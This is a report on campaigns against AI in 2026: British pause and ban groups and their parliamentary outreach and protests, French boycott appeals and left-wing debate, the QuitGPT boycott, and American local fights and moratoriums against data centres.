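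A pause could also slow safety research, because some problems may appear only in more capable models. PauseAI wants to halt the training of more powerful general systems, but researchers could still study existing ones. People disagree about whether researchers could learn enough from those, which matters a lot for deciding how long a pause should last. Critics also worry that a rival country would carry on regardless, and most campaigners respond that they want an international agreement.

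### Four groups with different demands

Transformer divides the movement into safety campaigners, who fear for humanity's survival, and ethics campaigners, who object to harms happening now. ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI belong mostly to the first camp. Pull the Plug is closer to the second, and says on its *About Us* page that it is not "anti-AI". It wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions about AI. Ministers would have to carry out those decisions, which might well include rejecting a pause.

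| Group | Demand | Method | Size | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Briefings for politicians, draft laws, tools for emailing representatives | 9 to 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026; a mailing list of more than 200,000 | Backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, posters, a campaign in universities | A listed team of five; hundreds at its marches | Memberships, foundations and individual donors |
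| PauseAI | A global pause on training the most powerful general systems until they are safe | Protests, meetings with politicians, conferences | Active in more than 14 countries | The UK branch costs about £100,000 a year and has relied on money from the international organisation |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people | Blockades of company offices | A small group based in Oakland, California, which in 2025 held weekly meetings in bars | Donations |

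City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Tallinn as a backer of ControlAI. A rich donor makes it easier for opponents to call a campaign manufactured, but PauseAI UK's budget would pay for only a few employees.

The groups have worked together despite their differences. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that there are "good points on both sides" and that campaigners can discuss present harms and possible future ones together. At the February march in London, speakers on extinction shared the programme with a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple. A musician in the crowd wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. The demand to "slow down" is vague enough for all of them to support, though they would probably disagree about how long the slowdown should last.

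### How ControlAI recruits politicians

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff write to a politician, ask for a meeting, explain the extinction risk in person and then ask the politician to sign a short statement. Later they ask signatories to speak publicly or to support an amendment or a bill. About three employees did most of this work in Britain, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author.

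ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures directly to them.

ControlAI won most of its support in Parliament through cold calls and conversations, with little coming directly from the viral videos that IBTimes UK described in June. Public concern may still have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, though that would be hard to measure.

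Two members of a volunteer community that works with ControlAI wrote the post, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Their figures come largely from ControlAI. The number of signatories is easier to trust than the conversion rate, because ControlAI publishes supporters' names.

### What the supporters signed

The statement is milder than ControlAI's current slogan. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says specialised AI benefits growth, science and public services. Its main claim is that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It says Britain should keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

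ControlAI now calls for a ban on developing superintelligence on its *Superintelligent AI* page, but the politicians who signed the statement should not all be counted as supporters of a ban. A politician could sign it without wanting one, and without expecting extinction, since the first sentence only reports what others have said.

CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025) reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025, and ControlAI had 125 by 5 May 2026. IBTimes UK's June 2026 figure of more than 100 was therefore already out of date. The most recent published count is "more than 125", which Fortune (2026) reported on 30 July.

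Of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed by May, 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the Commons.

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and over 40 now publicly support a Canadian statement, according to that employee's own account, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026).

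### What the signatures have led to

Two debates in the House of Lords followed the British campaign. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Eleven MPs from three parties backed the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale harm to human life. ControlAI, which helped to draft the amendment, calls this a "kill switch". The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

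On 8 September Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill, which would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. He told Parliament that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

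That letter's signatories called for a ban, so it is better evidence of support for one than the earlier statement. It has fewer signatories, perhaps because some people who signed the statement were unwilling to support a ban, or because ControlAI had less time to collect signatures.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. ControlAI has put its proposal before Parliament in under two years, but it has not persuaded the government, which controls the timetable.

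ControlAI gathered parliamentarians' names roughly twice as fast as Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, but its bill still isn't law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, did get a climate law after three and a half years. It had the signatures of 412 MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

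AI companies concentrate on ministers. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza concedes that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because ControlAI mostly approaches politicians outside the government. That focus may also partly explain why the campaign has many signatures but no ministerial backing.

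### The marches of 2026

PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two participants. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that he was one of them. These are the main protests of 2026, with the source of each count:

- **28 February, London.** PauseAI's own count was more than 300, and the figure of 500 for the whole day came from Pull the Plug. A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). That is almost certainly wrong, since the organisers had every reason to report a larger crowd and didn't.
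- **21 March, San Francisco.** Campaigners planned a march aimed at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), which gave no expected attendance because it appeared beforehand.
- **15 September, London.** PauseAI protested at the gates of Downing Street. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, but gave no figure for the crowd.
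- **November, San Francisco.** More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters as the company's shares began trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
- **21 November.** PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the attendance at around 1,000.
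- **5 December, London.** Mills reported "hundreds" at a march that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report in Telugu, describes the same route and adds that marchers feared losing jobs.

No independent body counted any of these crowds, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the growth is clear. PauseAI went from about 60 people at a London protest in the summer of 2025 to around 1,000 at its November rally. These protests are still tiny for London, where other causes have brought out hundreds of thousands. Tens of thousands of people signed up in September, but at most a small fraction of them marched.

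Some campaigners have rearranged their lives around the issue. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has suspended her degree because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she told the magazine. She volunteers for PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

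### The disagreement over blockades

Campaigners who expect human extinction within two years have little reason to wait for legislation. Stop AI, founded in 2024, has reached that conclusion. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. They have also tried to use the resulting trial to make their case. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represented members of the group, had a subpoena served on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a public event.

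PauseAI keeps its protests lawful. Both groups want attention, but PauseAI also wants meetings with politicians, and an MP who might support a pause will hesitate to appear beside people on trial. Blockading a company can also antagonise its employees, some of whom share the campaigners' fears and could become whistleblowers. But arrests make news, and a lawful march of 300 people is easy to ignore. Neither group has much evidence from AI protests that its method works better.

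Pull the Plug falls somewhere between them. It calls itself non-violent, but that doesn't rule out breaking the law, and Lurken's earlier group, Extinction Rebellion, became famous for blocking roads and bridges. So far, Pull the Plug's tactics have been fairly mild. The Contentious Politics of AI Network records that the group put up posters at OpenAI's London office over the use of AI in war. Police had reported no arrests at the December march by mid-afternoon.

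Even lawful protests cause arguments about tone. PauseAI had a long internal debate about a chant that told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement and ended with an insult. The chant could alienate AI researchers, whom some campaigners hope to win over.

### Violence in 2026

At the end of 2025, Stop AI expelled a co-founder, Sam Kirchner, after one of its leaders said Kirchner had punched him in a disagreement about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared days later. Fearing that he might attack OpenAI, Stop AI alerted the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

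In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas soon afterwards outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and listed the names and addresses of people in the industry. His public defender said he had been in a mental-health crisis. Both accounts could be true, and neither establishes how far any group influenced him.

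A few days before the attack, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data-centre project, and left a note that read "No data centers".

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI acknowledged that the suspect had joined its public chat server but said he had no role in the organisation. Critics argued that talk of imminent extinction encourages such attacks, and a person who believes it may indeed feel that anything is justified. But by the campaigners' own reasoning, violence is impractical as well as wrong. If competition keeps every company building, an attack on one executive would not stop the other companies, and it would make politicians less willing to pass the law that the campaigners think could stop them all.

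## The call to boycott generative AI

PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to restrain AI companies. In France, a group of writers, artists and politicians has asked the public to stop using the companies' products. Le Monde published their appeal on 18 June 2026. Alexandre Basquin, a communist senator from northern France, started the appeal, and about 150 people signed it.

*Intelectuais franceses denunciam a IA por buscar rebaixar o ser humano* (Araújo, 2026) names many of the signatories. They include Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022, and Marie NDiaye, Hervé Le Tellier and Mohamed Mbougar Sarr, who have each won the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award. The comics artist Enki Bilal and the former culture minister Françoise Nyssen also signed, as did doctors, researchers and lawyers.

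The appeal came out during VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, and a day after a G7 summit. According to Ground News' *IA Generative* (2026), which collects French press reports, Jeff Bezos was in Paris saying that AI would create jobs, and Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had just released €655 million to speed up the French state's use of AI.

### What the signatories ask for

The boycott is limited to consumer tools such as ChatGPT and is addressed to people who are not obliged to use AI. An accountant whose employer requires a chatbot could sign the appeal and still use it at work. The signatories did not want to wait for legislators to pass new laws, which they called "digues" (dykes), according to Clubic's *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026).

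They had some reason to be impatient. One deputy in the Assemblée nationale complained that members of the centrist group Ensemble pour la République had filed 110 amendments to the single-article Darcos bill on authors' rights.

The signatories mainly complain that AI threatens jobs, especially creative ones; weakens people's ability to think, especially young people's; and consumes too much electricity. They also worry about people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Carbon (2026) replied a day later on the free-market site Contrepoints with *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l’intelligence artificielle !*, mocking the signatories as people with petitions in their blood.

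Decent evidence supports the complaint about thinking, although it doesn't support a complete boycott. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Those students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but in a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% worse than the students who had never had it. A third group used a version that gave hints and held back the answers. They did far better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well in the exam. So a chatbot that hands out answers can harm learning, but a school could avoid most of the harm by choosing one that gives hints instead.

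The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use it more.

### The appeal with a thousand signatures

Another French boycott appeal had over a thousand signatories. It is almost certainly a different text. PulseAugur's *Professionals call for boycott of generative AI* describes the signatories as journalists, teachers and people who work in culture, and there are several times as many of them as signed in Le Monde. (The description is itself an AI-generated summary.)

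The thousand signatures may belong to a proposal by Scientifiques en rébellion, a group of activist scientists, for a "Sans-IAg" label, meaning "without generative AI". The only evidence of a connection is that the proposal is aimed at the same professions. *Plaidoyer pour un label Sans-IAg dans l'enseignement, la culture, le journalisme* (AgoraVox, 2026) reproduces the text, which models the label on the "fait maison" (home-made) sign in French restaurants. Restaurants can display that sign without prior certification, and writers or teachers could use the label in the same way. The group considered asking everyone who uses generative AI to declare it, but doubted that they would.

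A dishonest publisher could print an unchecked label on anything. Even a sympathetic publisher can make mistakes, as when the article calling for the label appeared under a picture credited to AI.

### From Hiatus to the doctoral theses

French opponents of AI had organised before 2026. A coalition called Hiatus released a manifesto at the end of January 2025, shortly before the government hosted an international AI summit in Paris. Le Monde (2025) published the manifesto on 6 February. The signatories included officials of Solidaires (a trade union federation), L'Atelier paysan (a cooperative that helps farmers make their own tools), the free-software association Framasoft and Scientifiques en rébellion. Some represented local groups such as Stop Micro, which opposes the expansion of chip factories near Grenoble.

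Hiatus (2025) says in its manifesto that AI increasingly serves authoritarian and imperialist projects. Hiatus demands democratic control of the technology and a "drastic limitation" of its uses, which only governments can deliver. The 2026 appeal also calls for legislation, but it asks individuals to boycott generative AI in the meantime.

Some of Hiatus's sympathisers criticised it. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer generally agrees with the organisations that signed, but argues in *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?* (Bortzmeyer, 2025) that they missed the target by giving AI too large a role. The objection also applies to the 2026 appeal, because many of the harms it describes, such as insecure work in the arts, are older than chatbots, and a person could stop using AI without changing them much.

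Researchers have brought the call to refuse generative AI into universities. In December 2025, members of Atécopol, a group of academics concerned with political ecology, launched a manifesto in which staff declare themselves conscientious objectors to generative AI in their institutions. Three professors who signed it gave interviews on *IAg*, a University of Montpellier radio programme. The day after the Le Monde appeal, the computer scientist Florence Maraninchi gave a talk at Sciences Po Lyon in favour of "active resistance". Her slides, *Peut-on utiliser les IA génératives (IAg) dans l’enseignement supérieur et la recherche ?* (2026), include a guarantee that she made them without generative AI.

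In November 2026 several hundred scientists went further and asked doctoral schools to explicitly ban the use of generative AI to write theses. Their appeal appeared in Mediapart, an investigative news site. La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026) summarises their main argument that a doctorate exists to teach research skills, which students don't acquire if they hand the writing to a machine. The scientists say generative AI has already led to shaky arguments and invented references in research papers, and to a rapid rise in submissions. They also object to the copying of tens of millions of works, the low pay of workers who label data, and the effects of data centres on nearby residents.

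The argument about skills is the most persuasive, because it would still hold if AI companies paid every author and ran on clean electricity. It also fits the results from the Turkish school. But it applies less well to a student who has done the thinking and wants help correcting her English. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and flags some human writing, though examiners can still question a candidate in person about what she wrote.

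In the latest French campaign, the collective IA Réveillons-nous held a press conference at a Paris theatre on 4 December 2026 to call for a citizens' convention on AI, similar to what Pull the Plug wants in Britain. La Brèche (2026) reports that the collective's founder, the musician Laura Operti, discovered she had been hired to play AI-generated music and refused the job. The collective has launched a petition to the Conseil économique, social et environnemental, a state advisory body.

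### Refuse it or own it

The French left disagrees about whether generative AI is worth having at all. Romaric Godin, who writes about economics for Mediapart, thinks it is not. *La gauche doit-elle céder au chant de l’IA générative ?* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes his argument that investors funded generative AI at the expense of technologies that might have met human needs better, and that it is designed to help capitalism deny its economic and ecological crises. He concludes that it is not a neutral tool that the left could use for other purposes.

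Godin also rejects public ownership. He argues that a state taking control of AI today would treat it as a raw material for a capitalist economy and try to make it abundant, when it should be used sparingly. Some owners of capital would lose power to others, but capital would remain at the centre of society.

The opposite case appeared in September in Nos Révolutions, a communist outlet, and on L'Insoumission, a site close to the left-wing party La France insoumise. *Faut-il arrêter l'IA… ou la socialiser ?* (Pompougnac, 2026) describes AI as a highly collective productive force. Language models absorb large parts of humanity's intellectual heritage, and anyone can question them in their own language without knowing code or professional jargon. They help with tedious and creative work. If a model's value comes from what everybody has written, socialists have an obvious reason to want it collectively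 owned.

The editorial also dismisses Silicon Valley's warnings of catastrophe, noting that no disaster followed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. That is weak evidence, since the letter was mainly about systems more powerful than those of the time. But critics of AI companies can disagree sharply about these warnings, which are PauseAI's main reason to act.

Both positions have older roots. Socialter's *La gauche face à l'IA*, published in January 2026, goes back to Karl Marx, who saw that a machine lets its owner save on labour but could also give workers more free time if they escape the capitalist organisation of production. Followers of the French technology critic Jacques Ellul are on the other side, and some of them reject modern technology as a whole. The researcher Irénée Régnauld tells Socialter that such a critique is bound to stay marginal, because people who treat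 all technology as one thing can't discuss which uses to choose collectively. That objection works less well against Godin, who rejects one technology and says money should have gone to other technologies.

Whether Godin is right about public ownership depends largely on the government in charge. A public developer could pay artists, publish its training data and refuse some customers. But Lecornu's €655 million was meant to spread AI through the state faster, which is roughly what Godin predicts. Public ownership alone would not give an illustrator a say over her drawings. France probably could not socialise a company based in California, but it could take over Mistral or build a new developer.

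A government that bought AI companies now would also risk taking on their losses. In *L’intelligence artificielle générative, entre prédation et effondrement* (2026), published in the left-wing weekly Politis, the economist Mireille Bruyère argues that AI is a gigantic bubble in an economy without productivity gains.

The two camps can still join the same boycott. Someone who wants a public chatbot may be happy to give up ChatGPT.

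### QuitGPT

The American campaign QuitGPT targets only OpenAI. It began in early 2026 after news that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Super PACs are political funds that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The organisers also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applications with a tool based on an OpenAI model. They asked people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and tell others.

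MIT Technology Review reported in February that about 17,000 people had signed up on the QuitGPT campaign's website. On 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had broken with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within days QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants, and later in March, 2.5 million.

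Those totals include people who only shared a post or signed up on the website, so they are not a count of cancelled subscriptions. Nobody outside the campaign can check them.

Independent data show a reaction. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before. New downloads fell by 13% that day and 5% the next. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51% on 28 February, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

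These figures come from a single weekend, and a percentage change is hard to interpret without knowing how many people it represents. Uninstalling the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or prevent someone from using ChatGPT in a browser. The Pentagon agreement seems to have influenced people more than the campaign did, since QuitGPT had existed for weeks without a comparable jump.

Many who left ChatGPT evidently moved to another chatbot. This fits QuitGPT's aims but is the opposite of what the signatories in Le Monde want. Being able to switch also makes QuitGPT easier to join, because participants give up very little. OpenAI could in principle end QuitGPT's boycott by changing its behaviour, but no company can satisfy people who object to generative AI in general.

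### Whether a boycott can work

The most obvious way to hurt a company is to stop paying it. At the end of February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid. Suppose that all 2.5 million people claimed by QuitGPT left for good:

- If they were typical users, about 140,000 of them had a subscription. At $20 a month, OpenAI would lose some $33 million a year.
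- If every one of them had a subscription, it would lose $600 million a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the loss would be between 0.2% and 3% of that. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because many participants may only have shared a post. Users who don't pay still use computing power, so the company may save money when they leave, though it loses the chance to show them advertisements or sell them a subscription later.

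The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from people who pay for ChatGPT. Anthropic, by contrast, earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses. A consumer boycott could therefore seriously hurt OpenAI if it grew to many times its claimed size, but would barely affect Anthropic.

Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (July 2026) made a similar point about the Le Monde appeal. People can still avoid opening ChatGPT, but companies are adding AI to search engines, professional software, customer service, phones and televisions. The appeal also exempts people who have to use AI at work, and their employers are the customers that matter most to a company like Anthropic. A university or large firm that refused to buy AI would have more effect than thousands of individuals, which is one reason to take the campaigns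 in French universities seriously.

Most successful boycotts work because executives want to protect their company's reputation, not because sales fall. The sociologist Brayden King, who studied boycotts of large American companies, found that press coverage mattered more than the number of consumers who took part. Even among boycotts that made the national news, only a minority won concessions.

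In March, OpenAI added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans to its Pentagon agreement, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The boycott may have contributed, but so may OpenAI's employees, some of whom had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. The change did not address Brockman's donation, the campaign's original complaint. Coca-Cola's return to films without AI is a better example of the effect of reputation, since nobody had organised a boycott of the drink. It was also an easier concession because Coca-Cola, unlike OpenAI, can sell its product without AI.

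A boycott may also change what people consider acceptable. The "Sans-IAg" label and the proposed ban on AI in doctoral theses would both do this by making people proud to do without AI or embarrassed to rely on it. Some of that embarrassment already exists. In experiments with more than 4,400 people, Jessica Reif and colleagues at Duke University found that people expect others to think less of them for using AI at work, and that others do judge AI users as lazier and less competent.

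But people who fear such judgements can hide their use of AI, and the AI company then loses no income. Reif and colleagues also found that managers who frequently used AI did not penalise job candidates for using it. If that holds more widely, the stigma will fade as more people adopt the technology. ChatGPT's weekly users had more than doubled in the year before QuitGPT's busiest weekend.

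## Residents who oppose data centres

Unlike ChatGPT, which people can stop using, a nearby data centre can't be avoided without moving house. Residents can object to a data centre without having a view on chatbots. Most of their complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise, farmland and tax breaks, or about how local officials make decisions.

By August 2026 researchers had found 580 local opposition groups on Facebook with more than 640,000 members, according to Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the opposition, because one person can join several groups and some members may only want news. The researchers say they also miss people who organise offline or on other platforms, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing data center opposition* (2026).

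### What residents say

Residents complain that they will bear the costs of a project whose profits go elsewhere. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter and said utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time". Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, also cites pollution and tax breaks, and says localities have to manage the consequences "while corporations pocket the profits".

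In dry places, people worry more about water. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, Jeffrey (2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, says one large data centre can use as much water as her whole town. Colorado depends on mountain snow for much of its water, and Lochbuie has passed a five-year moratorium on approving AI data centres.

Many residents also say that officials decided without them. In Mount Orab, Ohio, local officials signed an agreement to keep their talks with a developer confidential, according to *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* by Hunterbrook, a news outlet tied to an investment fund. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, since landowners may raise their prices once they know who is buying. But secrecy also means neighbours may not hear of a project until officials have discussed it for months.

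In April 2026, the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich asked people to report concerns about data centres near them, and 3,862 did so within a month, according to The Brockovich Report's *If Data Centers Are So Great*. These people chose to respond, so the figure doesn't measure how common such concerns are.

Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, have challenged pollution from xAI's data centre there. Mahoney connects their campaign to an older demand from Black environmental activists for a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods.

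### How a local fight works

The rules differ between American states, but a dispute usually goes through some of these steps:

1. **Rezoning request.** A developer agrees to buy land, often farmland near a large power line. If local zoning rules reserve the land for farming, the developer asks the town, township or county to change them.
2. **Hearing.** A planning commission studies the request and hears from the public, and then an elected board votes. Andy Cvengros, who works on data centres for the property firm JLL, told Fortune (2026) of seven or eight recent deals in which opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put signs in people's yards.
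3. **Moratorium.** The board may temporarily stop accepting or approving applications while it writes new rules. State law usually limits how long it can do this and what reasons it can give. Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year pause in February 2026 on the grounds that it needed time to assess its regulations, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.
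4. **Lawsuit.** A developer can sue over a refusal or a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million.
5. **Referendum or recall.** Residents in some states can collect signatures to put a rezoning to a public vote, or to remove the officials who approved it.

Residents who defeat a project at the last step may still face another one. Voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, rejected a rezoning in August 2026. By December, the developer behind a nearby Google data centre was exploring another project in the township, according to *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026).

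Residents have fewer options when the builder doesn't need the town's permission. The University of Michigan plans a computing centre in Ypsilanti with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two campaigners, describes how local officials tried to obstruct the project indirectly. The township paused large expansions of electrical infrastructure for six months, and the water board said it wouldn't serve data centres for up to a year, but the university confirmed it would build anyway.

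### Saline Township, Michigan

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres for a data centre that Oracle would use to serve OpenAI. Residents filled the township hall that September and objected to the noise, the risk to their wells and possible electricity shortages. The board voted 4–1 against the rezoning, according to The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial*.

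Two days later the developer and the families who owned the land sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. Under Michigan law, a local government can't completely ban a lawful use of land if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for that use (Michigan Public, 2026).

Saline Township's lawyers gave residents two reasons to settle with the developer. One said a judge could assess the need for a data centre across the surrounding area, perhaps the whole county, and not just in the township, according to The Sun Times News. The other warned that the developer might add a claim for damages. He mentioned a northern Michigan township that had to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, though he called such an outcome rare (Planet Detroit, 2025). The same amount would be about $22,000 per resident in Saline Township.

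The board discussed the case behind closed doors for more than two hours, then approved a settlement, with only the township supervisor opposed. On 15 October the settlement became a consent judgment, an agreement that a court makes binding. The developer promised $8 million for local fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund, and accepted limits on noise and water use. The $14 million was about 0.2% of the project's cost, then estimated at $7 billion.

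In December 2025 Michigan's utility regulator approved contracts to supply the site with electricity, without the full hearing that the state's attorney general had wanted.

Residents kept trying to reopen the decision. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, argued that the board had never voted in public to settle, and that the settlement was a form of conditional rezoning that the township's rules forbid. A judge refused to let her join the case. In January 2026 the board changed its zoning map to show the data centre. Residents complained that this deprived them of a referendum, while Related Digital said the new map only recorded what the court had already approved, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026).

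Major construction was under way by April. The township had agreed in the settlement to halve the project's property tax for 12 years, and in July it had to approve that tax break. By then the project's value had risen from $4.8 billion to $43 billion. Residents spoke against the tax break for nearly two hours. The board granted it, but only on the project's original value, which reduced the tax break from $147 million a year to less than $20 million, according to Gardner (2026), in *Massive data center wins local tax break*.

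The residents had persuaded their elected board and still lost, because the board thought it couldn't afford to defend its decision in court. Nobody knows whether the developer would have won. A moratorium might have given the township time to write rules for data centres before an application arrived, but it was too late once the developer had sued.

### How many places have acted

The most useful recent count comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors public meetings and sells the information to developers, among others. Its *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counts 270 local governments that adopted a moratorium between January and early September 2026, and another 25 that extended an existing one. The headline figure of 632 also includes places that had only proposed a moratorium or ordered a study. GatherGov used an AI model to sort the meetings. It probably counted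 some places twice, because the tracker's main categories add up to more than 632.

Other totals vary widely, mostly because they count different things:

- Tilton analysed nearly 700 local measures recorded by FracTracker Alliance, which maps energy projects and data centres. Governments had enacted 84% of them by August, but the list includes changes to zoning rules as well as moratoriums and bans.
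- Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave its figure in October for moratoriums and bans.
- The National League of Cities listed 76 attempts, most of them successful, and three permanent bans. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) notes that the list is not exhaustive.
- Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) had 148 moratoriums in force in April, but these include pauses on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining.

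The number of local measures against data centres is still growing. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 passed or proposed in California between June and October. In late November, the city council of Aurora, Colorado, adopted a data centre moratorium that runs through September 2027 (Harford, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*, 2026).

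Most moratoriums last between 6 and 18 months, and many may only delay construction. Social Circle, Georgia, let its pause lapse once it had passed new rules, while DeKalb County in the same state extended its own until March 2027. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data and consult people. Small towns find this hard to do. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, local officials said they mostly learned from informal calls to their counterparts elsewhere.

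The moratoriums are also often in places where they can't stop much construction. Tilton found that three-quarters of the local measures were in metropolitan areas, while developers plan two-thirds of new data centres in rural areas.

### A Dutch town that stopped Meta

Dutch residents had a similar fight several years earlier. Meta wanted to build one of Europe's largest data centres on farmland in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, and the town council approved the plan in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed the project won the council election. The national government owned part of the land, and the Dutch Senate had asked it not to help the project. Meta suspended the plan and later dropped it.

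Zeewolde's opponents had two advantages over Saline Township's. An election came soon after the decision, and the developer needed land from a government that had become reluctant to sell it. The Netherlands then restricted very large data centres to a few locations. Amsterdam had already paused new sites and later confined them to designated areas. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers* recommends Amsterdam's approach to other European communities as an example of what zoning can do.

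### Electricity bills

American data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to government-backed estimates in Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. That growth can raise or lower other customers' bills.

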